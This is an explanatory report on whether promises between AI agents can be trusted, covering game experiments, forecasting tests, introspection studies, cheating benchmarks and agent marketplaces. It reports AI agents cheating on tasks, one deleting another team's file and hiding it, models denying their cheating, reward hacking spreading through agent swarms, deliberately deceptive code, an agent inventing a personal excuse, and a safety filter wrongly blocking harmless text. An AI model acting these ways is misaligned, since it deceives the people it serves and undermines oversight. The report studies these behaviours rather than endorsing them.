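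The models did much better in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where cooperating is each player's best choice if the other cooperates. The average payoff was 4.96 out of a possible 5 with simple records, compared with 3.67 without a device and 4.33 with contracts. Records didn't prevent cooperation when nobody was tempted to cheat. The builder of the weather service will be tempted to cheat, and on this evidence a public record alone gives the agent with the spare processor hours only a weak reason to trust the builder. Giving all agents the same rule for judging records might help, but Tewolde and colleagues leave that for later work.

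### Agents that learned to use contracts

Contracts had already worked for much simpler agents, which learn from scratch by trial and error, using rewards. In *Get It in Writing* (2023, first posted in 2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let one such agent propose payments before each game and let any other agent veto them.

The game Cleanup resembles the earlier game of apples and pollution. Agents earn 1 for each apple they eat and nothing for clearing waste from a river, so selfish agents let the waste build up. Under a contract, the other agents can pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes. In another game, slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can offer to pay the cars to let it through.

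The experiments covered groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Agents with contracts did far better than selfish agents without them in every case but one, a two-agent game with so much room that the agents rarely got in each other's way. In the three more complex games, agents with contracts also matched or beat a single controller that ran all the agents for their joint benefit. Letting agents give each other rewards without a contract did not solve the problem.

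Contracts also did poorly at first in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The agents had to judge which contracts to propose and accept while they were still learning how to play under them, so their estimates of what a contract was worth were unreliable. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by imposing contracts at random for the first nine tenths of training, so that the agents could learn what each one led to. In the last tenth, the agents learned to propose and accept contracts.

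Of these experiments, this one comes closest to making agents estimate what a deal is worth, but its agents did so by playing the same game for millions of steps under every sort of contract. The agent with the spare processor hours can't try out the first year of the weather service before deciding.

The proposer also has a lot of power. In the cap game, Bill could propose a contract that makes both players give and charges Rose a fee of 1 for signing. He would get 3 and she would get 1, which is what she would get without a deal. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that a single proposer who can write any contract will achieve the highest total payoff but keep the whole gain. If several agents can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed.

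In a simpler kind of contract, the agents promise each other a share of what they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how large the shares must be for cooperation to become everyone's best choice. In the cap game, each player must promise just over a third. If Bill and Rose each promise 40%, and he gives his cap, she gets 2 by giving hers and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 by keeping it. If he keeps his, she gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by giving hers and 1 by keeping it.

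The weather-service builder is also offering a share of its earnings, but in exchange for processor time: a tenth of the profit for 80 hours. Willis and colleagues point out that buying a stake in another agent's future rewards requires working out a fair price, and they present their own method as a way to avoid this. They leave open how anyone would enforce the transfers. The agent considering the builder's offer still has to decide whether the share is worth the hours, and it still needs a way to enforce payment.

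### Programs that other agents can read

In theory, Bill and Rose could do without a contract if each could read the program that will make the other's decision. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read such programs well enough. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates.

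The best model, o4-mini, predicted the programs correctly 88% of the time after the researchers had deleted the comments and disguised the programs' names. When they replaced every name in the code with gibberish, it was still right 84% of the time. Models were less accurate at predicting programs that make random choices.

Whether 88% is good enough depends on how common honest programs are. Suppose a reader is equally accurate with honest and dishonest programs. If half of all programs are honest, a program that passes the reader's inspection is 88% likely to be honest. If only one in ten is honest, that falls to about 45%, and Bill should keep his cap. A dishonest promiser would also write its program to fool the reader, which the library's programs weren't written to do.

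In the next experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each program received the other's code and then played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game in which two players collect coins and can take each other's coins. The agents could then study the results and rewrite their programs, with ten rewrites in all. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive whenever it helped.

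The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed to mislead. However, they did not earn substantially more than their opponents, and the honest agents lost only moderate amounts to them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which agents would take over if the higher-scoring ones spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up entirely honest or entirely deceptive, depending on how it began. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over.

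It is unclear how much of this was due to readable code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and doesn't need to read its code. The main experiment also had no comparison group of agents that couldn't see each other's programs. The honest agents may have survived because the game was repeated.

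In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had two agents take turns rewriting their programs. On each turn, o4-mini read the other agent's program and wrote the best program it could in response, then improved it using the scores and any error messages. The agents quickly found the best possible outcome in three simple games, even though in one of them both players could lose 30 points if their choices didn't match.

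Both players always received the same payoff in those games, so neither could gain by cheating. The results show that a language model can use another agent's code to coordinate with it, but they are not evidence about promises. The agents did much worse in a harder game that required them to move around a grid and pick up food together. They occasionally came close to the best score but not consistently, and some of their programs crashed. A promisee that accepts a program as a guarantee should therefore test that it runs.

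### Strategies in plain prose

An agent's strategy could also be a short document in English. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine of these, ranging from "I always SHARE" to rules about how the other player treats third parties. In each round, one player has 60 units and must either split them equally or keep them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Each strategy played against all nine, including itself, in both roles, for a total of 81 decisions.

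Glass assumes that each additional unit is worth less to a player than the last. Sixty units are worth 4.11 and 30 are worth 3.43, so a player who shares half of 60 units loses only 0.68, while the other player gains 3.43.

Mirror won with 59.1 points by sharing with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategy that always shares came second to last, with 48.1. The strategy that always takes came last, with 40.4, because only the strategy that always shares would share with it. Publishing a strategy therefore helped a player if the strategy rewarded others for cooperating.

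Two strategies designed with good intentions, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, punished each other. Cooperation coalition takes from anybody who shares with selfish players, because such sharing keeps selfishness profitable. Chivalry takes from anybody who would take from an unconditionally generous player. Under each strategy's rule, the other therefore counts as a wrongdoer. Two agents could both be trustworthy by their own standards and still fail to cooperate, even after reading each other's rules in full.

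When Mirror meets itself, each copy shares only if the other does, so both sharing and both taking would fit the rule. Two FairBots avoid this problem because Löb's theorem guarantees that they find a proof of cooperation. Mirror's text provides no such guarantee, and the judge chose sharing. Glass defends this kind of choice by appealing to what the strategy's author evidently intends. An agent relying on such a text as a promise would want to know in advance who will interpret it.

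The choice of judge made little difference here. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 78. Fable 5's safety filter wrongly flagged Chivalry's text as a cybersecurity threat and blocked eight decisions, so another Claude model made them instead.

The results also depend on each extra unit being worth less than the one before. If every unit is worth the same, sharing creates no value, and Glass finds that the case for cooperation disappears. The language models only applied strategies they were given rather than trying to win the game, and a strategy could not declare one action and take another.

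### Guaranteed payments and known values

The same is true of the other deals in these experiments, because the software that runs the game also carries them out. Christoffersen and colleagues say their set-up has "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". An agent can't refuse to pay, though it can refuse to clean the river. Mediators always follow their published plans, and each agent's moves come from the program it shows the others.

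Less reliable enforcement could change the results a lot. The earlier contract pays 1.5 to anyone who gives a cap. If each payment has only a 60% chance of arriving, it is worth 0.9 on average, which is less than the 1 that a player gains by keeping, so both will keep. Rose's harsher contract, with its payments of 5 and 8, makes giving better by 13 points, so it would work even if only one payment in ten arrived. But a player who broke it could end up with −10. The games allow this because players can go into debt without limit, whereas the weather-service builder can't pay more than it has.

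In the language-model games with contracts and mediators, the prompt also lists the points for every combination of choices, and a point is worth the same to everyone. A player has to predict what the others will do, but doesn't have to estimate what each outcome is worth. These experiments therefore test whether agents can make promises credible, but not whether the recipient can work out what a promise is worth. The exception is the experiments with trial-and-error agents, which had millions of practice steps in which to work this out.

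Researchers could test this by changing the trust game so that the business knows how much it will multiply the investor's money and the investor does not. The business could make any claims it liked, and the investor could pay for evidence from elsewhere before deciding. Even with a perfectly enforced contract to share the proceeds equally, investing another $4 would be profitable only if the business more than doubled it. The researchers could then compare the investor's estimate with the true figure and see how far the business's claims had distorted the estimate.

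## Tests of how well AI systems predict events and each other's conduct

The agent with the spare processor hours cannot value the builder's promise until it forecasts how much profit the weather service will make and whether the builder will pay. Researchers have tested these two forecasting skills separately.

### Forecasting events

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as very good human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which AI bots and ten professionals give probabilities for the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

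The score is calculated by dividing the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the bots put an event at 80% and the professionals at 70%, and it happens, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about 13 points. If it doesn't happen, the bots lose 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 41 points. If the true chance was 70%, the bots lose almost 3 points on average, so a forecaster does best by giving the probability it believes.

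When an event has a 50% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 54% scores about 0.3 points lower on average than one who answers 50%, and a forecaster who answers 79% scores about 20 points lower. An error of four percentage points would do little harm to the newcomer that valued its promise at 59 units. If the chance of a shutdown were four percentage points higher than the newcomer estimated, and the chance of full payment four percentage points lower, the promise would still be worth about 55 units.

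These averages cover fairly few questions. In the spring 2026 contest, the bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points over 99 questions, and the margin of error ran from a deficit of almost 5 points to a lead of more than 2. Metaculus warns that this does not prove a tie. The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a promisee that wants a second opinion should ask a few good forecasters rather than all of them.

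The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Good Judgment, which sells predictions by superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models haven't matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

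Even if AI systems really tied with experts, the promisee wouldn't know how accurate either side was, since two equally bad forecasts of the weather service's profit would tie. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting sunrises is unimpressive, so contests can only compare forecasters with one another.

### Promises that fall due in years

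The spring contest's questions covered events between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus reminded its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a three-month forecast but much less helpful for a promise due in five years.

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance each month that something will ruin a promise, and another thinks the chance is 2%. They would put the chance that the promise survives three months at 97% and 94%, and the chance that it survives five years at 55% and 30%. The first forecaster would therefore value a five-year promise at nearly twice as much as the second would, but a short contest would need a lot of questions to show which of them is right.

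Nobody can score a five-year forecast for five years, and by then the model that made it will be long out of date. The top forecasting bots also rely heavily on searching the news, and there won't be much news about the finances of a weather service that doesn't exist yet. Much of what the promisee can find may come from the builder.

### Forecasting another model's choices

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek against simple programs, some of which adapt to their opponent. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. The researchers knew the exact probability of each program's next move, so they could measure how far off the models' forecasts were.

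GPT-5.4 was good at using information about its opponent's beliefs but bad at inferring those beliefs from past moves. In one test, it picked the best move in 67% of 54 decisions, which rose to 96% when the researchers told it what the opponent believed. When it had to infer the beliefs from past moves, its estimates were worse than if it had always answered 50%.

Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model trained to predict these programs, was typically off by about 11 percentage points when given the opponent's type and settings, and by 23 without them. The processor agent would probably learn more from seeing the builder's instructions than from a list of its past moves. But the builder will be harder to predict than these programs and may have reasons to hide its plans.

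*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer could predict a model's decisions by inferring a single underlying belief in each case. The inferred beliefs accounted for 60–90% of the variation in highly capable models' actions, but much less of the variation in weaker models' actions. More capable promisers may therefore be easier to predict, at least for a promisee that has seen them make similar decisions.

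*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained models to read one record of another model's reasoning and predict whether that other model would give the same answer if run again. These forecasters beat strong models without this training, but the method relied on starting from a copy of the model being predicted. The builder's developer has a copy, but the processor agent has one only if the developer publishes or shares the model.

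### Whether a promiser knows itself better than others do

A promiser may also predict its own conduct better than the promisee can, which could prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a promisee values its processor time at 50 units, and a builder who values it at 70 promises 100 units later in return. Half of all builders keep such promises 90% of the time, and the other half 30%. If neither side can tell which kind the builder is, the promise is worth 60 units to the promisee and the builder can expect to give up 60 on average, so both gain.

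If builders *do* know whether they are reliable, the reliable ones don't make the offer, because they expect to give up 90 for something worth 70. Only unreliable builders make it, so it is worth 30 and the promisee should refuse. A smaller promise doesn't help, because a reliable builder can promise at most about 78 units without expecting a loss, and if unreliable builders make the same offer, it is worth only about 47 to the promisee.

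Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found some evidence that models can predict their own behavior better than other models can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character would be, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own responses better than Llama did.

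The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer if asked "Are you sure?", a question closer to promise-keeping. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The models also couldn't predict features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. An agent that promised to run a weather service for a year and then pay a debt would have to produce many long responses to keep its promise.

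Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is real. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that others predict a model's choices better from its own explanations of them than from explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict themselves and each other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another group's argument that models are simply better at predicting models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. If so, a promisee built on a close relative of the promiser's model would share most of the advantage.

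*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard that better suits the promisee's problem. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a model has to be more reliable about itself than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation, and apparent successes can fail this test. The promisee needs to know only whether it can match the builder's forecast with a reasonable amount of computation, not whether the builder can introspect.

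Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, come closest to answering that. They measured how nine models behaved in tests of such things as cheating, caving in to pressure and lying, then compared several ways of predicting which situations would bring out the behaviour most often. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
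|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Other models' behaviour was the best overall predictor of how a model would behave, but it was useless in one test of whether agents follow the policies they work under. Models differ a lot in whether they follow such policies, so the recipient of a promise would need evidence about the particular agent that made it.

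Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model's past results to the model itself and to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4. The analyst predicted the models better than they predicted themselves, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. In the test of lying under pressure, the correlation was 0.66 for the analyst and 0.21 for the models. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A builder's insistence that it would never default is therefore very weak evidence for the promisee.

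On this evidence, introspection doesn't yet give promisers much advantage over promisees. They may still know things the promisee doesn't, such as their instructions and plans. In Shi and colleagues' repeated games, for example, agents planned most of their breaches before making the promise.

### Public records of cheating

A promisee can also use test results from someone other than the promiser. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

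OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The promisee therefore needs to verify exactly which model the builder runs on, because a builder running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would benefit from claiming to run on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test. Results from such tests are much better evidence of a model's conduct than the model's own account. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

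Measuring cheating, however, usually depends on people or language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable, as Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

### Updating on one kept promise

A promisee with no record of the builder's promises can use the cheating rate of the builder's model as its starting estimate of the chance that the builder will break one. One way to weight that estimate is to count it as a certain number of earlier promises. If the rate is 8% and counts as ten promises, the promisee starts as if it had seen the builder break 0.8 out of 10. After the builder keeps a real promise, the estimate falls to 0.8 out of 11, or 7.3%.

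| Model | Starting chance of a breach | After one kept promise, if the rate counts as ten promises | After one kept promise, if it counts as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 57.1% | 41.9% |

The less the promisee trusts the cheating rate as a guide to promises, the more it should learn from what the builder does. When the estimated chance of a breach starts low, a broken promise changes it much more than a kept one. If the promisee gives the cheating rate as much weight as ten observed promises, one breach would raise the estimated chance that GPT-6.2 Astra breaks a promise from 0.8% to 9.8%.

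If the promised tenth of the profit is again worth 125 hours when paid, the promisee should give up its 80 hours only if it thinks the chance of a breach is below 36%. A builder running on Gemini 4 Neon would meet this condition from the start. One running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would first have to keep two promises if the promisee gives the cheating rate the same weight as two observed promises, or eight if it gives the rate the weight of ten. The promisee should count only promises that the builder had a comparable reason to break.

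The weight should probably be low, because cheating on a task is not the same as breaking a promise. The agent that deleted the file hadn't promised the other team anything. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but we can't tell from Gray Swan's figures whether it extends to promises. Shi and colleagues found that even rates of promise-breaking don't carry over well from one game to another. Records of real payments, such as those on blockchains, would be more relevant if the promisee could rely on them.

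An average cheating rate can also hide which scenarios a model cheats in. A model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario gets the same score as one that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. If that scenario resembles paying a debt, the second model's promise to repay is worthless. Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test.

The builder's conduct may also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone did so in most cases after seeing a teammate cheat, and many copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A promisee that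 starts from a cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too optimistic about a builder in a team.

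## What deployed agent markets show

Before relying on the builder, the agent with the spare processor hours could check how the builder has treated earlier customers. A public register for this purpose opened in January 2026. It follows the ERC-8004 standard and runs on several blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected its entries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

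### What the register contains

The standard describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that explains what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry lets customers score the agent. Independent checkers would use the third registry to record verdicts on the agent's work.

An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. Scores are attached to the agent's number, so they carry over to the new owner. A builder with a bad record could therefore buy an identity with good scores.

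By mid-May the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents, but few of them look like working businesses:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
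| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Xiong and colleagues call the services in the second row "live", but they counted every service listed in a valid file, whether or not it worked. ASPERN, a website that tracks agents' finances, tried to contact 2,579 computers that supposedly host agents, and only 683 answered.

The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many could keep a promise. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions had created almost half of all the agents registered there. On BNB Smart Chain, two stock descriptions covered 85% of the agents that had a usable description. Some of these patterns are innocent. One account on Base received 6,975 new identities and passed nearly all of them on to other addresses, apparently as part of a platform's sign-up process.

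### Scores for a few cents or less

The reputation registry bars only an agent's owner and operators from scoring it, and an owner can get around this by opening a new account. Reviewers don't have to show that they were customers, and at least 98.7% of the scores on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers hadn't made any payments of the kind that agents there usually accept.

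The scores have no common scale either. Under the label "review", some people on Ethereum scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. If one customer gives an agent a perfect 5 and another gives it a perfect 100, its average is 52.5.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a single score can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent that, but an owner could still add perfect scores. If an agent has four scores averaging 80, four more of 100 will raise its average to 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, one perfect score was enough to reach 90, and the only cost was the transaction fee.

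A dishonest builder can therefore get a high score about as easily as an honest one, so a high score should barely change the promisee's estimate. The standard includes a warning against relying on the raw average, and users are expected to choose reviewers they trust. That works for a promisee that already knows which reviewers are honest, but a newcomer doesn't know whom to trust.

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers that one person might control by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer and grouping those with a common source. A common source doesn't prove common control, because a company might fund accounts for many honest customers. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers gave all 29,444 scores.

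Fewer agents on Ethereum lose all their feedback when the flagged reviewers' scores are removed, because those reviewers gave only 41% of the scores there. Among agents that kept some feedback, the flagged scores typically raised an agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The study didn't examine whether anyone has lost money by trusting these scores, and there may not be much to lose yet. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. Manipulating its score would cost 1/259 of that amount.

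Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring each score to refer to a real payment or task, replacing the average with a median, and limiting the influence of accounts that share a funder. An owner could get around the first remedy by hiring its own agent through a second account and getting the money back, minus fees. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in commerce between AI agents, lists such sham trades among the weaknesses of reputation systems.

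### Whether independent checks have begun

The third registry in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* could give the recipient of a promise much better evidence. It allows for checkers that repeat the work with their own money at stake, supply a cryptographic proof, or rely on secure hardware.

But on April 26 this registry was running only on test networks while its designers finished the part that uses secure hardware, according to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026). Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the main networks by mid-May. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that the standard was live on its own blockchain but named only the identity and reputation registries. Nillion (2026) has launched a checking service that works with the standard, but it runs on Nillion's own network and isn't the shared registry. Nothing in the announcements up to July indicates that the shared registry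 has opened anywhere agents handle real money.

A validation registry wouldn't solve the whole problem. Under the design in Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), whoever requests a check also chooses the checker. An agent's builder could choose a friend, so the recipient of a promise should request its own check.

### One escrowed job, from deposit to release

Agents on Base can already hold payments in escrow through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system from the company Virtuals Protocol. Suppose the weather-service builder uses it to hire another agent, for $10, to label satellite images. Xiong and colleagues describe the stages:

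1. The builder opens a job. The system records the two parties, the $10 budget, a deadline and, if they want one, an evaluator.
2. The builder signs an authorisation to pay $10 in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. A payment company submits it, and the money moves into an escrow contract that all jobs share.
3. The system marks the job as funded.
4. The labeller does the work, and the evaluator checks it.
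5. If the work passes, the contract pays the labeller $10 minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If it fails, or the deadline passes, the builder gets a refund.

The blockchain's record of these steps should be better evidence of reliability than any score if a promisee can connect an agent's finished jobs to its registered identity. Both are public, but they are hard to connect. The deposit carries no job number, and all deposits go to the same address. The labeller also collects its pay at a different address from the one it gives in the ERC-8004 register, and Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between the two sets of addresses. An agent could show that it controls both addresses by signing a message with their keys, but it would have a reason to do so only if its record was good.

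Escrow is also far from universal. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on Virtuals' platform had done over $3 million of business with no escrow or verification. The estimate comes from the team behind ERC-8183, the proposed standard for escrowed jobs.

### Corrupting the evaluator

If software can't check the labels, the evaluator decides where the $10 goes. Mao and colleagues describe four ways to exploit this. The labeller could bribe the evaluator to approve bad work. An attacker could register many evaluators, so that one of them is likely to get the job. The labeller and the evaluator could secretly have the same owner. Or an attacker could watch for the transaction that assigns an evaluator and get its own transaction in first, putting an impostor in the honest evaluator's place. Mao and colleagues worked these out from the system's design and don't report any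 actual cases.

They suggest making evaluators post a deposit that they lose for misconduct, watching for odd patterns of approval, and using randomly chosen committees. Committees help only if most of the available evaluators are honest. An attacker that runs 30% of the evaluators would control a single randomly chosen evaluator 30% of the time, but a majority of a five-member committee only 16% of the time. With 60%, it would control a single evaluator 60% of the time and a committee majority 68% of the time. Evidence from ERC-8004 suggests that an attacker could easily reach 60% if new identities cost almost nothing.

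### An underwriter for failed jobs

Hua and colleagues give an example of how an underwriter would cover a job under their Agentic Risk Standard. Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent asks for a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter offers to cover the $10 for a 20-cent premium if the agent posts $1 as collateral.

Once Andy has paid the premium and the agent has posted its dollar, the $10 can be released. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt to an evaluator. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter compensates Andy up to an agreed limit. If the agent refuses to post collateral, the deal can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

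With $1 of collateral in hand, the underwriter could lose $9. A premium of 20 cents therefore suggests that it puts the chance of failure at no more than about 2%. But the underwriter's estimate may be wrong in a predictable direction. Hua and colleagues model it as

estimated risk = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the true chance of failure, *m* is the share of bad jobs that the underwriter misses, and *f* is the share of good jobs that it wrongly suspects. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, and the underwriter misses 10% of bad jobs and suspects 5% of good ones. Its estimate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or almost 6%. For a very reliable agent, the premium would mostly reflect false alarms, and a promisee that took it at face value would be too pessimistic.

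The evidence for the standard is a simulation of 5,000 jobs, with simple rules for how customers and agents decide. The failure rates are invented, and Hua and colleagues say they didn't try to match real ones. The simulation can test whether the standard's rules work together, but not whether anyone would sell this insurance at a price customers would pay. Each simulated customer also judges an agent from a noisy record of 100 past jobs, which is much better information than ERC-8004 provides.

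Three of the seven authors work for firms in the industry. Two are at t54.ai, which hosts the standard's code, and one is at Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol. Their affiliations are no reason to dismiss the design, but a year of claims paid by an independent insurer would be far stronger evidence for it.

### Who kept the promises in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded physical goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a budget of $100 and a Claude agent to trade for them. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained with each other on Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

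Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel but carried out the deals from only one, in which all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants didn't know which version was real until they had completed a final survey. Agents in the other three versions made similar promises, but none were fulfilled, regardless of what the agents had intended.

In the real version, people kept their agents' promises by bringing their belongings to the office and swapping them. One agent had offered a day with its owner's dog, and that took place too.

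Anthropic also guaranteed payment, so sellers didn't have to trust buyers. After the experiment, it gave each person a gift card for $100, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. A seller could still have refused to hand over a snowboard, but would have had to explain this to a colleague and their employer. Project Deal is therefore good evidence that agents can agree on deals that people will honour, but it provides almost no evidence about whether agents keep their own promises.

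It is more informative about valuation. In two of the versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model than Opus. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

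The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the midpoint, while people with Opus agents rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A recipient who relies on a weak agent to value a promise may therefore accept poor terms without realising it.

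An agent can also misjudge what something is worth to the person it represents. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but a second copy was presumably worth much less to him than the first.

Even in this friendly setting, the agents said some untrue things. While negotiating over the dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The lie did no harm, but a promisee has to consider that an agent may invent facts even when nobody has told it to deceive.

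### Who answers for a broken promise

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. A promisee's owner has to pursue the person or company behind the agent, who may not be obvious. Mao and colleagues point out that different firms may have supplied the model, the software around it and its tools, and yet another may have deployed the agent. They propose requiring anyone who deploys an agent to handle money to prove their legal identity first. ERC-8004 doesn't require this, so an agent's registration may lead only to a blockchain address.

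The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic agents to form contracts with each other even if no person reviewed the terms, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. The association, a nonprofit that resolves disputes outside court, argues that agents lack a reliable record of what they agreed. In June 2026 it launched a free standard for keeping such records, together with the blockchain company Integra Ledger and founding contributors that include Google and IBM.

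Under this protocol, a seller publishes its terms with a checksum of the text. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the terms and confirms that they match the checksum. The checksum then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about what the terms were, either side can recalculate the checksum from its copy and compare it with the recorded one.

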